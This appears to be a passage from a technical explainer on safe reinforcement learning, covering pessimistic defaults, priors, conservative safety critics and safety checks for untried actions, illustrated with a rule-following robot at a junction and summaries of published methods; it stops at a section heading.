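An agent can handle uncertainty differently in its reward table and its penalty table. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes OptPess-LP, which overestimates both rewards and costs. High reward estimates encourage the agent to visit unfamiliar state-action pairs, and high cost estimates discourage it from using policies that might be unsafe. Unlike the agent of Huang and colleagues, this one isn't given the costs in advance and learns them from experience.

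For each step of the episode, the agent keeps an average reward r̂ and an average cost ĉ for every pair, and computes an uncertainty term from the visit count:

β(s,a) = √(Z / max(n(s,a), 1))

Z is a logarithm that depends on the size of the world, the number of episodes and the permitted chance of failure. The agent then uses these estimates:

reward: r̂(s,a) + α_r β(s,a)

cost: ĉ(s,a) + (1 + HS) β(s,a)

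By this formula, the average cost of an untried pair is 0, because the sum over its records is empty. The default zero is still in the table, but the agent always adds a margin before using it. In a world with two states, three actions, two steps per episode, a million episodes and a 5% chance of failure, the margin for an untried pair is about 24, while the true cost of any step is at most 1. The margin falls to 0.1 after about 57,000 tries.

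The programmer sets a limit τ on the expected cost of an episode and supplies a baseline policy that is strictly safe, meaning its expected cost c⁰ is below τ. The agent follows the baseline until its high estimate of the baseline's cost falls below (τ + c⁰)/2. After that, it chooses the policy with the highest estimated reward among those with an estimated cost of at most τ.

The robot could use "stop in the corridor" as its baseline, with an expected penalty of 0. If τ is 0.05, the margin for "stop" must fall below 0.025, which takes at least 910,000 of the million episodes. The robot learns almost nothing during those episodes, because "stop" never takes it to J.

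The size of the reward bonus, α_r, also depends on the gap between τ and c⁰. With a gap of 0.05, α_r is 805, while the cost multiplier is 5. The large bonus offsets the caution that the cost margin imposes, so the agent still tries to learn about high-reward policies when few are eligible.

Liu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the agent uses has an expected cost of at most τ. They call this zero constraint violation, but individual episodes can still break rules, as with the method of Huang and colleagues. For a large number of episodes K, the regret is on the order of (H³/(τ − c⁰)) × √(S³AK), so it grows without limit as the baseline's cost c⁰ approaches τ.

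*DOPE* (2021) adds a third estimate, of where actions lead. The agent is optimistic about this and about its objective, choosing the most favourable transition probabilities that fit its data, but pessimistic about the safety constraint. In the first few episodes, the margins for this pessimism may be so large that no policy satisfies the constraint, so the agent follows a safe baseline policy for a number of episodes that the programmer calculates in advance.

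Both methods assume that someone has already found a safe policy. Liu and colleagues also offer OptPess-PrimalDual for cases where the programmer knows only that such a policy exists and how much penalty it incurs. This version has to explore more freely, so it subtracts the uncertainty from the penalty estimate instead of adding it. An untried pair then gets an estimated penalty below zero and looks even safer than in a penalty table full of zeros. Only a stricter limit makes the agent cautious, and the agent gradually relaxes that limit towards τ.

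The guarantee is weaker as a result. The agent's total violation stays below a constant however many episodes it runs, but the total adds up each episode's expected cost minus τ, so episodes below τ count as negative. A robot could exceed the limit in some episodes and offset the excess by stopping in the corridor in others.

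## Pessimistic defaults and priors over untried actions

A pessimistic default is a starting value that marks an untried state-action pair as unsafe until there is evidence that it is safe. In a penalty table, the obvious choice is the lowest value any pair could have, −1/(1−γ), which is −10 for the robot. This default keeps a greedy agent away from untried actions, which it would favour under an optimistic start.

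### Starting the penalty table at −10

Suppose the programmer fills the penalty table with −10 and the robot learns from the same log as before. The converged values are:

| Pair | Learned, started at 0 | Learned, started at −10 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| K, stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| K, forward | 0 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| J, left | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| J, right | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| J, through | 0 | −10 | −1 |

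Only the estimate for "through" is now wrong, and it makes the action look worse than it is. At J the robot discards "through". "Left" and "right" are tied at −1, so the robot picks "left", which has the lower violation count. In the corridor it picks "stop".

The value of "forward" is correct because the default of −10 is too low to be the maximum over the entries at J. The default affects the values of earlier actions only when they lead to a state where every action is untried. If the log contained a trip to another junction but no action taken there, the action leading to it would get 0.9 × (−10) = −9.

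In a deterministic world, no entry that starts at −10 can rise above its true value. Each target is the real penalty plus the discounted best entry of the next state, so if that entry doesn't exceed its true value, the target doesn't either. A check that reads the table can then err only by rejecting a compliant action. This guarantee fails when outcomes are random. If an action breaks a rule on half its tries and the learning rate is 1/n(s,a), a first try that doesn't break the rule raises the action's entry from −10 to 0.

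The initial value fades slowly, which now delays approvals. With α = 0.1, the entry for "stop" after n tries is −10 × 0.9^n, so a check that approves values above −0.5 rejects "stop" until the robot has done it 29 times.

The violation counts also need a pessimistic default. The action "through" still has a count of 0, so a check that uses only the counts would approve it as before. The programmer could start every count at the number of rules in force, the most any action can break.

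### What the robot never learns

Suppose "through" were harmless and earned a reward of 3. The best plan would be to go forward and then through. But the log would still have no record of "through", so the robot would learn the same table and stop in the corridor. If someone placed it at J, it would turn left and break a rule even though a compliant action was available.

Letting the robot keep learning in the building doesn't correct this, because a greedy robot never chooses an action with an entry of −10 over one with an entry of −1.

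Without a log, the default can even cause violations. Suppose the robot starts in the corridor with every entry at −10 and a learning rate of 1/n(s,a), and picks at random. If it stops, the entry for "stop" rises to 0 and it stops from then on. If it goes forward, the first update raises "forward" to −9, above the −10 for "stop", and the action it tries at J rises to −1, so it repeats the same route forever. In half of all runs, the robot breaks at least one rule in every episode without ever trying "stop", and in one run in six it repeats "through".

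So a pessimistic default works only if the agent already knows a compliant action. In the first example the log supplied one.

### Huh and Yang's experiment

Huh and Yang (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications*, used a pessimistic default to find out which states are safe. Their table holds the probability that the agent will reach an unsafe state, so 1 is the worst value. A state belongs to the safe set if some policy keeps that probability at or below a tolerance, which they set at 0.2. Because the learner starts with no knowledge, they consider it safe to assume that unvisited states very probably lead to failure. They acknowledge a drawback: the agent stays inside the states it knows and is unlikely to correct its estimate for a safe state it has wrongly judged unsafe.

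Their remedy keeps the pessimistic default but lets the agent explore as long as the total risk stays within the tolerance. For example, an agent might face five states in a row and know that the first three are safe. At the third state, it may step towards the unknown fourth with a probability of 0.2. Even if failure there were certain, the total risk would be 0.2, which is within the tolerance. If the agent comes back unharmed, it lowers its risk estimate for the fourth state and can add that state to the safe set. In general, the exploring agent follows the riskiest policy that still meets the tolerance from every state already classed as safe, so with a tolerance of 0 it couldn't explore at all.

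Huh and Yang tested the explorer on a point moving along a line. The agent controlled the point's acceleration, but with probability one half its choice was replaced with full acceleration. The agent failed if the point left a fixed range of positions and speeds. All the starting values were drawn at random from between 0.99 and 1. Huh and Yang ran 20 random seeds, each with 100 policy improvements a million steps apart, and compared the explorer with ordinary Q-learning and with a cautious version that doesn't explore.

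On average, the explorer found 44% of the true safe set and ordinary Q-learning found 34%. After up to a hundred million steps, the explorer still classed more than half of the safe states as unsafe. It also classed some unsafe states as safe, despite its pessimistic start.

Huh and Yang attribute these errors to a general limitation of tabular Q-learning. Their evidence is that the share of wrongly included states was only 5% greater in the explorer's safe set than in the baseline's. They expect the errors to almost disappear with a suitable learning rate and a discount factor close to 1.

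The comparison suggests that exploration isn't the main cause, but it doesn't identify the cause, because the experiments used only one learning rate and one discount factor. Discounting probably explains little, because with γ = 0.9999 a failure 1,000 steps away keeps 90% of its weight. For failures within that distance, discounting could mislabel only states with a true risk between 0.2 and about 0.22. Sampling noise is a likelier cause, because each policy improvement favours actions whose risk the agent has underestimated by chance, just as the maximum in the penalty table favours actions with lucky results. A pessimistic initial value doesn't protect against this once the agent has visited a state often enough for that value to fade.

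All three methods began with the same values, so the experiment measures the benefit of exploring from a pessimistic start. It doesn't show how a table initialized to 0 would have performed.

Huh and Yang also tried a neural-network version on a simulated robot arm. They set the network's constants so that it initially gave nearly every pair a risk of 1, and filled a fifth of each training batch with unsafe examples so that later updates wouldn't erase what it had learned about them. Here the explorer falsely approved 4.1% of states, compared with 7.3% for ordinary learning, because it collected more data near the dangerous region.

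### Explicit priors

The learning rate determines how much evidence it takes to overturn a starting value such as −10 or 0.99, but programmers usually choose that rate for other reasons. A prior, which is a probability distribution describing how likely each possible value of an unknown quantity is before any data is seen, makes the required amount of evidence explicit.

For an action that breaks a rule with some fixed but unknown probability, the usual choice is a Beta(a,b) distribution. After k violations in n tries, the mean estimate of that probability is

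(a + k) / (a + b + n)

The prior therefore has the same effect as a imaginary violations and b imaginary clean tries. Beta(1,1) treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely and gives an untried action an estimate of 0.5. Beta(9,1) gives it 0.9. If every real try is clean, the estimates fall like this:

| Clean tries | Beta(1,1) | Beta(9,1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.818 |
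| 10 | 0.083 | 0.450 |
| 18 | 0.050 | 0.321 |
| 170 | 0.006 | 0.050 |

A check that approves estimates of at most 0.05 would approve the action after 18 tries without a violation under the first prior and after 170 under the second. Under either prior, each violation adds 20 to the number of tries required.

With a = b = 0, the formula is undefined (0/0) for an untried action and gives exactly 0 after one clean try. A table with a learning rate of 1/n(s,a) computes the same averages, except that the programmer sets the initial value for an untried action.

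After 18 clean tries under a Beta(1,1) prior, the estimated chance that the action breaks a rule is 0.05. That estimate is only an average over the possible values, and there is still a 38% chance that the action breaks a rule more than 5% of the time. Getting that chance below 5% takes 58 clean tries in total.

#### Choosing the prior

An untried action's estimate depends only on the values someone chooses for a and b. Beta(1,19) has a mean of 0.05, so the same check would approve every untried action in the building, just as it does with the default zero.

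A prior fitted to the log is too favourable to the untried actions that depend on it, though it may seem more objective, because a careful operator tends to avoid the worst actions. For example, if 5% of the logged actions broke a rule, the programmer could give every untried action a mean of 0.05. That mean would be too low for the actions the operator avoided because they were more likely to break a rule.

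The form of the prior can be wrong too. The Beta formula assumes that every try has the same chance of a violation. If a ward is private only at night and the state doesn't include the time, 170 clean daytime visits are no evidence about visits at night. In a deterministic building the formula is too cautious, because one clean try is enough to show that the action is safe. A better prior there would allow only the probabilities 0 and 1.

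Like a violation count, the estimate covers only one step, so a check that uses it approves "forward". After 1,000 clean records, the estimate for "forward" under Beta(1,1) is about 0.001. To account for later steps, the program has to put the estimates into the penalty table as expected penalties.

That causes a problem at J for an agent that takes the action with the highest value. Suppose the log has 100 records of "left", all violations. Under Beta(1,1), the expected penalty for "left" is −101/102, or about −0.99, while "through" gets −0.5, so the agent goes through. Beta(9,1) lowers "through" to −0.9, but the agent still chooses it. Any prior that leaves some chance of compliance makes an untried action look better than one that has always broken a rule. The default of −10 avoids this because it is lower than −1, the penalty for a certain violation. A prior on the chance of a violation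 is better suited to a check with a fixed threshold, which rejects all three actions at J, than to an agent that must rank them.

### Unseen transitions in a cautious learner

The same idea extends from violations to the places an action can lead. Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2020), in *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints*, use a Dirichlet distribution, which generalises the Beta to more than two outcomes. For each pair their agent keeps a total, Ψ(s,a), which starts at 1, and a count for each next state, ψ(s,a,s′), which starts at 0. It estimates the probability of a next state as ψ(s,a,s′)/Ψ(s,a). The risk of an action over the next H steps is then

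U(s,a) = 1 − Σ P(s,a,s′) u(s′)

where P is the estimated probability and u(s′) is the estimated chance of staying in safe states from s′ onwards, even if the agent picks the worst action at each later step.

For an untried action, every ψ is 0, so the sum is 0 and the risk is 1. This pessimistic default follows from the arithmetic, so nobody has to choose a bad starting value. It lasts only until the action is first tried. The total then becomes 2, and the program also sets the count for the observed next state to 2, so the agent assigns probability 1 to reaching that state whenever it takes the action.

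The programmer can also override the default by supplying a prior over the transitions. In Hasanbeig and colleagues' first experiment, a robot had to cross a bridge between unsafe cells on a slippery 20-by-20 grid. Under the prior they supplied, every move succeeded, but in fact 15% of moves took the robot to a random cell in its neighbourhood.

The agent combines an ordinary Q-learner that pursues the goal with a cautious part that restricts the learner's choices. The cautious part blocks any action whose risk reaches a set limit and at first allows only the least risky of the rest. As the agent visits a state more often, the cautious part allows more actions there and looks fewer steps ahead.

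| Experiment | Failures without the cautious part | Failures with it |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery grid, 500 episodes | 36.48% | 0% |
| Pac-Man, 20,000 episodes | 52.69% | 10.77% |

On the grid the agent also learned faster with the cautious part, in 170 episodes instead of 500.

The grid result shows that a wrong prior doesn't always make an agent unsafe, but this agent had other protection. It could see which cells were unsafe up to two moves away, so it had to learn only how its own moves worked. Hasanbeig and colleagues chose a lenient risk limit of 0.82 to suit this grid and advise a more conservative one in an unknown environment. The result probably came more from the visible labels and from trying the least risky action first than from the limit, although the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

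### Evidence from similar pairs

*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2020) introduces a method that uses safe state-action pairs to judge similar ones that are untried. The paper gives the example of a tightrope walker, who can practise on a wire close to the ground before crossing between two buildings.

The programmer supplies two functions. The first matches each outcome of one state-action pair with the equivalent outcome of another. For example, moving one cell to the right in one room is equivalent to moving one cell to the right in another. The second gives an upper bound, Δ, on how much the two pairs' outcome probabilities can differ in total. With these functions, a thousand tries of one pair also reduce the uncertainty about its analogue, which the agent may never have tried.

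Every state-action pair outside an initial safe set starts as forbidden. The agent allows a new pair only after establishing every state the pair could lead to and a safe way back from each. In a random environment, it is hard to establish that an outcome can't happen, so the method needs a known lower bound, τ, on the probability of any possible outcome, like the ρ of Castellano and colleagues. If τ is 0.1, a possible outcome has less than a 1% chance of not occurring in 44 tries.

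The same number determines how close an analogy must be. Roderick and colleagues assume that for each pair on the way back, the safe set contains an analogue with Δ of at most τ/4, or 0.025 here. If an outcome is impossible for the analogue, its probability for the untried pair is at most 0.025. That is below τ, so the outcome must be impossible there too.

They prove that, with high probability, the agent never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs, and that it acts almost as well as the best safe policy on all but a limited number of steps. They point out that this safety guarantee is much stronger than high-probability safety on each step, since repeated risks add up.

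They tested the method on a grid of islands surrounded by dangerous cells and on a platform game with sand, ice and concrete. In the game, two pairs were analogous if they had the same action and surface and differed only in horizontal position. The average numbers of unsafe states reached were:

| Method | Island grid | Platform game |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based interval estimation | 85 | 83 |
| R-max | 5,016 | 542 |
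| ε-greedy | 915 | 768 |
| Methods restricted to pairs proved safe | 0 | 0 |

The first three methods used the same analogies, so the analogies alone didn't keep the agent safe. The difference in safety came from refusing every pair until the evidence was complete.

The programmer must, however, tell the agent in advance which pairs are immediately dangerous, and the agent learns only which other pairs lead to those. The analogies can also be wrong. If the programmer declares "through" at J similar to a harmless passage elsewhere, the proof no longer applies, and the agent discovers the danger only by going through.

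### Critics trained to overestimate risk

A pessimistic starting value might not last in a neural network, so later methods build pessimism into the training. They use a critic, a network that estimates an action's value or risk for the part of the agent that chooses actions.

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, train a critic to overestimate the probability of a catastrophic failure, such as a walking robot falling over. They add two terms to the usual training objective. One raises the estimates for actions the current policy would choose, and the other lowers the estimates for actions in the records. For a table, setting the derivative of this objective to zero gives

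estimate = target + w × (π/β − 1)

where π is the policy's probability of choosing the action, β is the action's share of the records in that state, and w is the weight of the extra terms. With w = 0.1 the effect is:

| Policy chooses it | Share of the records | Change in the estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | +0.40 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 50% | −0.08 |
| 50% | none | rises without limit |

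With a table, the penalty would be largest for an untried action that the policy would select. In a network, the shared weights weaken this effect.

The third row of the table matters for a safety check because the critic can underestimate the risk of a single action, even though it overestimates risk on average over the policy's own choices. An action that fails 8% of the time could get an estimate of 0 if the policy rarely chooses it. If a programmer copied the critic into a check for a different policy, the check might approve that action.

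The agent draws an action from its policy and carries it out only if the estimated risk is below a threshold. Otherwise it draws again, up to 100 times, and if nothing passes, it takes the action with the lowest estimate. The threshold is (1−γ) times the permitted failure rate minus the previous round's rate, with the subtraction done first. With γ = 0.99, a permitted rate of 3% and a previous rate of 1%, it is 0.0002. If the previous rate exceeds 3%, the threshold is negative and the agent takes the action with the lowest estimate at every step. At J, this kind of rule would at least give the robot an action to take when the check rejects everything.

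Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method in five simulated robot tasks, with four random seeds. It cut failures during training by up to half compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, with similar or better task rewards. They also proved an upper bound on each new policy's failure probability, provided the new policy stays close to the previous one.

The agent failed quite often at first, even with a permitted failure rate of 0. The paper attributes this mainly to the critic's errors early in training. The failure rate fell quickly and was below the permitted level after about 500 episodes.

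### Inventing untried pairs to penalise

An agent that learns only from a log, as the robot does, can't try an action and use its failure to correct the critic. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (Tao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this case with FASP, a method that generates state-action pairs missing from the log and trains the critic to assign them high costs.

The program first scores each logged pair by the worst cost that followed within a set number of steps, with later costs discounted. A pair that isn't itself a violation can therefore get a bad score, as "forward" should. A generative network then learns to produce pairs similar to those in the log, and a classifier trained on the scores picks out the unsafe ones. To get unfamiliar pairs, the program uses the network to generate pairs for scores and costs outside the range of the log, and keeps those that the network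 reconstructs badly. Finally, it trains the cost critic so that its average estimate for both groups is at least a set threshold, and trains the reward critic to give them low rewards.

Across nine simulated tasks with three random seeds each, the average results were as follows, with any cost below 1 counting as safe:

| Method | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| FASP | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| FISOR, with hard safety constraints | 0.48 | 0.25 |
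| Imitation of the safe records only | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Constrained Decision Transformer | 0.74 | 1.11 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning with a cost penalty | 0.76 | 8.35 |

Tao and colleagues also measured the price of caution. As they increased the number of steps that the score looks ahead, the classifier marked more pairs as unsafe:

| Steps ahead | Car circling: reward, cost | Point robot: reward, cost | Running ant: reward, cost |
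|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03, 2.40 | 0.97, 4.50 | 1.21, 2.66 |
| 6 | 1.00, 0.89 | 0.83, 1.13 | 0.89, 1.22 |
| 14 | 0.67, 0.02 | 0.86, 0.46 | 0.83, 0.07 |
| 24 | 0.62, 0.00 | 0.31, 0.13 | 0.41, 0.00 |
| 32 | 0.53, 0.00 | 0.29, 0.03 | 0.00, 0.00 |

At 32 steps the ant was perfectly safe but earned no reward, like the robot that stops in the corridor. The best setting was 6 steps for the car and 14 for the other two. The researchers found these settings by running the trained agents in the simulator, which a designer with only a log can't do.

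The protection covers only pairs that the generator produces and pairs that resemble them. If it never produces "through" at J, nothing directly raises the estimated cost of that action. The method also assumes that similar actions in similar states cause similar numbers of violations, which can fail at a doorway with a private ward on one side. Tao and colleagues offer a proof that the critic overestimates the costs of unsafe and unfamiliar pairs, but one step divides by the pair's frequency in the log, which is zero for an untried pair. The proof as written therefore doesn't cover untried pairs, though its conclusion may well hold for them because the upward push on the estimate grows as the frequency shrinks.

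### A safe policy as the prior

The programmer can supply a policy known to be safe instead of a number for each untried pair. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) call this a policy prior in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*. It may perform poorly at the task, and it may come from a simulator or from cautious training on old data. Their algorithm, SOOPER, uses it as a fallback while the agent learns a better policy.

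Before each action, the agent adds the cost already incurred in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost of taking the action and then following the safe policy. This estimate is the cost predicted by a learned model of the world, plus a margin that grows with the model's uncertainty. If the total is below the budget, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the safe policy chooses the action.

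For the robot, let the cost be the number of rules broken, and let the safe policy stop in the corridor and turn left at J. With a budget of 0.05, going forward exceeds the budget, because turning left afterwards has a cost of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. With a budget of 1, the robot may go to J. If it then proposes "through", a model with no data on that action might predict a cost of 0. The program would block the action only if the margin were at least 1/0.9, or about 1.11.

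The agent does its riskier learning inside the model. A simulated episode ends whenever the real agent would have had to switch to the safe policy, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward that policy would have earned. This encourages it to find routes that are both safe and more rewarding. An uncertainty bonus also encourages it to collect data on unfamiliar actions when the budget allows, which a fixed default of −10 never does.

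Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode and the agent's performance approaches the best possible. The proof requires a safe policy, a model with reliable uncertainty estimates, and known limits on how sharply the costs and the dynamics can change. A rule that takes effect at the doorway of a ward violates the last condition, because the cost jumps from 0 to 1 there. In practice, the program measures uncertainty by how much the predictions of several neural networks differ, but the networks can all make the same wrong prediction.

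In five simulated tasks, the agent began with a safe policy trained under slightly wrong dynamics. Its method was the only one tested that stayed within the budget on all five, and it matched or beat the others on the tasks where they did too. The method was also tested on a real remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. Over five runs, the car learned to earn about twice the reward of its starting policy and stayed within the budget throughout.

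A single episode can still exceed the budget, as in the methods of Huang, Liu and their colleagues. Wendl and colleagues leave open how to guarantee that the agent avoids particular states with high probability, and how to learn in one run without resets.

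## What a safety check should require before it approves an action

A check that reads only violation counts approves "through" because a default zero and a measured zero look the same in the table. The visit count n(s,a) separates them, and storing it takes one extra integer per state-action pair. A check that reads both counts can return three verdicts instead of two:

| Tries on record | Violation count | Verdict |
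|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | unknown |
| some, but fewer than N | 0 | unknown |
| N or more | 0 | approved |
| any number above 0 | above 0 | rejected |

N is the number of clean tries the designer requires. One is enough in the robot's building, because nothing there is random. With N = 1, the check approves "stop" and "forward", rejects "left" and "right", and returns "unknown" for "through". It is still wrong about "forward", because it doesn't account for what the robot can do at J.

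The visit count must count separate tries. If the programmer adds 1 at every update, six records replayed fifty times are counted as 300 tries. The count must also stay with the table when the table is copied. In the hospital pharmacy, if the first robot had kept a visit count, the engineer who copied its tables into a check for the second robot would have seen that "unlock" had a count of 0.

Keeping "unknown" separate from "rejected" is useful because the designer can investigate an unknown action. More data won't make the rejected action "left" compliant, but a theorem prover, a simulation or a person who knows the building could determine whether the unknown action "through" is. If Neufeld's reporting module also ran the prover for unknown actions, it would find the three violations at J. A designer with a precomputed filter can tell whether an action itself breaks a rule without visit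 counts, but still needs them to learn where the action leads.

### Refusing by default, and what to do instead

When the robot has to move, the program must either approve or refuse an action whose safety is unknown. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, 1975) recommends fail-safe defaults, a long-standing principle in computer security. Under this principle, a system should grant access only where someone has given permission. The alternative is to list what is forbidden and allow the rest.

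They argue that a forgotten permission is easier to discover than a forgotten prohibition. A legitimate user who is turned away soon complains, but in normal use nobody may notice that the system lets in a person it should have kept out.

A table of violation counts that starts at zero works like a list of prohibitions, so any action without a recorded violation is allowed. Because the entry at J is missing, the robot can go through, and the reporting module writes nothing. If the check treats "unknown" as a refusal, the missing entry causes a refusal that an engineer can look up.

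This can leave the robot with no approved action. At J, the check rejects two actions and returns "unknown" for the third. The robot can't stand still there, and elsewhere standing still may be dangerous, as it is for a car on a level crossing.

The usual reply is a fallback policy, which the designer chooses in advance for situations where the check refuses the proposed action. At J, the fallback could turn left, which breaks one rule, and report the violation. Wendl and colleagues, whose agent has this kind of fallback, argue that it can also guide exploration towards promising parts of the environment.

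But the fallback needs evidence too. If it took the action with the lowest stored violation count, it would choose "through", and the check would have achieved nothing. It should rank only actions with measured or derived counts, or follow a policy that someone has verified separately. Keeping the robot out of places like J is better still, but this requires the check to look more than one step ahead.

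### How many clean tries are enough

If a violation is a fixed property of the state-action pair, as in Neufeld's 2024 system, one try settles the immediate count.

If violations are random, no number of clean tries proves that an action never breaks a rule, but they do limit how often it can. Suppose an action breaks a rule with probability p on each try, independently of the other tries. The chance of n clean tries in a row is (1−p)^n. A 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

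p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For larger n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) explained this rule to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

| Clean tries | 95% upper bound on p | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | none |
| 1 | 95% | 300% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 59 | 4.95% | 5.1% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 299 | 0.997% | 1.003% |

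With no tries, (1−p)^0 is 1 for every p, so the data rule out no value of p and the bound stays at 100%. This corresponds to the verdict "unknown". The formula needs no prior, but it gives nearly the same answer as the Beta(1,1) prior. For a 5% limit, it requires 59 clean tries instead of 58.

A limit of 1% therefore requires 299 clean tries for a single pair. A table with 1,000 pairs needs more per pair, because if every pair broke a rule on exactly 1% of its tries, about 50 would still get through 299 tries without a violation. To be 95% confident about all 1,000 together, the designer can divide the 5% chance of error equally among them. Each pair then needs 986 clean tries, or 986,000 in total.

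#### When the data depend on earlier results

An agent returns to actions that went well, so the ones it relies on are disproportionately those that got lucky. The figure of 986 allows for this, unlike the figure of 299, because its bounds hold for all 1,000 pairs together, whichever of them the agent later favours.

Deciding when to stop after seeing the results also makes wrong approvals more likely. After recording one violation, an engineer could switch to the matching requirement for a 1% limit, which is at most one violation in 473 tries. Each requirement on its own wrongly approves an action with a 1% violation rate at most 5% of the time, but accepting a pass on either one raises this to about 7.6%. The verdict table above avoids this problem because one violation permanently rejects the pair, but it also rejects some actions that are well within the limit. An action that breaks a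 rule once in 10,000 tries has a 3% chance of failing during its 299 tries.

Requiring more tries doesn't help if the tries in the log differ from the ones the robot will make. If an operator steers through a ward only after checking that it is empty, and the log doesn't record that check, then a thousand clean trips are no evidence about entering an occupied ward. If the ward is occupied 40% of the time and the robot never checks, it will break the rule against entering occupied wards on 40% of its trips.

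#### When the environment changes

The bound also applies only to the environment that produced the tries. If someone moves a wall or installs a faster motor, the old records limit the new risk only if the designer can put a limit on the size of the change. For example, if the change shifts at most 5% of the probability between outcomes, 299 clean tries from before the change give an upper bound of about 6% afterward. Without such a limit, the bound returns to 100% and the check should reset the visit count to 0.

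A new rule is easier to deal with because the old records still show where each action leads. If they contain enough detail, a program can apply the new rule to them and recompute the violation counts.

Some methods transfer safety knowledge between environments on purpose. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) first train an agent where failures are tolerable, such as in a simulation or with a slow-moving robot, to learn a safety critic that estimates the probability of failure after each action. The agent then learns a new task while the program blocks actions whose estimated risk is too high. In simulated navigation, walking and object handling, this led to substantially fewer failures than earlier methods. However, the critic estimates risk under the first environment's dynamics, so data showing that an action is safe for a slow robot isn't evidence that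 it is safe for a fast one.

### Checking where an action leads

The check so far approves "forward" because the action breaks no rule. Also checking the action's long-run penalty value doesn't help, because the default zero for "through" has already spread back into that value. The check has to examine the action's successors, the states it can lead to, and confirm that the robot has an acceptable action there that the data support.

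Fujimoto and colleagues' restriction of the maximum to logged actions, which they call batch-constrained Q-learning, removes "through" from the target for "forward":

0 + 0.9 × max(−1, −1) = −0.9

This is the true value. But the rule requires at least one recorded action in every state the log reaches. If the log ended as the robot arrived at J, the program would have no recorded actions there to take the maximum over, and it would need a default again.

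An action isn't safe just because the data support it. Lim and colleagues point out that learning methods of this kind usually don't assume that the data are free of unsafe states. At J, both actions that the log supports break rules. A check therefore has to test separately whether the data cover an action and whether the action follows the rules.

#### Copying the old policy where data are thin

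*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) introduces SPIBB, a method that improves an existing policy, the baseline, using data gathered with it. As *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers* (2023) defines it, the method treats a state-action pair as unknown if it appears at most N times in the data. The new policy must give each unknown pair the same probability as the baseline did, but it can improve on the baseline everywhere else.

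If the baseline never went through at J, the new policy never will either, whatever value the table holds for that action. But if the baseline was an older controller that went through on 1% of its visits, there is a 37% chance that 100 visits to J include none where it went through. The new policy would then also go through 1% of the time and could turn left on the other 99%.

*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) describes a variant that may take probability away from an unknown action, but only if the action's estimated value is worse than the current policy's. At J, the default zero is higher than −1, so the action would keep its 1% probability. In both versions, the restriction stops the default zero from making the robot less safe than the baseline, but it can't make the robot safer.

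This limit also shows in the guarantee. "Safe" here means that, with high probability, the new policy's expected return is at most slightly below the baseline's. *More for Less* (2023) gives the number of tries that each pair outside the unknown set needs:

N = (32 V²/(ζ²(1−γ)²)) × log(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ)

V is the largest possible return, ζ is the permitted loss, and δ is the permitted chance of failure. With two states, three actions, γ = 0.9, V = 1, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, N is about 2.2 million. In practice, programmers treat N as a setting to tune.

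#### Weighting actions by a safe policy

In Safe-Support Q-learning, Lim and colleagues replace the yes-or-no restriction with a weighting. They assume a behaviour policy, π_b, that stays within a safe set but is random enough to explore it. It may come from a hand-written controller or from a network trained to imitate safe records. For a finite list of actions, the learned policy chooses each one with a probability proportional to

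π_b(a|s) × exp(Q(s,a)/λ)

where λ determines how strongly the policy favours high values. An action to which π_b gives a probability of 0 keeps that probability however high its Q-value is.

The probability has to be exactly zero. Suppose a designer applied this formula to the robot's penalty table with λ = 0.1, and a fitted π_b gave "through" a probability of 1%. Its default value of 0 is so much better than −1 that the robot at J would go through on 99.6% of its visits. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that a policy fitted to safe data can give some probability to things outside the data. They therefore train only on the safe records and don't use the fitted policy to collect new experience. They also say that their assumption of a policy that never leaves the safe set is mainly conceptual and may be hard to satisfy.

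#### Passing verdicts back

The three verdicts can spread backwards as values do. A state gets the best verdict among its actions, because the robot can choose its action. A state-action pair gets the worst of its own verdict and those of its possible next states, because the robot can't choose where it lands. "Forward" then gets "unknown", since the best verdict at J is the "unknown" for "through". This is less definite than −0.9 but reflects the log more accurately, because the robot could pass J without a violation if "through" were harmless. If a filter derives that "through" breaks three rules, every verdict at J becomes "rejected", and so does the verdict for "forward".

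When outcomes are random, an action may also lead to a state it hasn't led to before. The designer can use the earlier records to list the action's next states and the later ones as a test. If 299 later tries bring no violation and no state outside the list, the 1% bound covers both. The list has to be made before the test, because a list that drew on the test records would include every state they reached. An action with a million equally likely outcomes could then pass, even though almost every try would lead somewhere new.

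This rule is too strict for a world where every action carries some risk. Media Streaming, one of the test environments for the method in the next section, has a data buffer that must never run empty. On each step a packet leaves with probability 0.7, and the faster of the two filling actions adds one with probability 0.9, so the level falls on at least 7% of steps. With one packet left, both actions can empty the buffer, so a long enough log leads the check to reject both. It then rejects every action that can lead to that level, and so on up to a full buffer. Emptying a full buffer would take a very unlikely run of steps, so the check needs to take probabilities into account here.

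### RECREG, a shield with a backup policy

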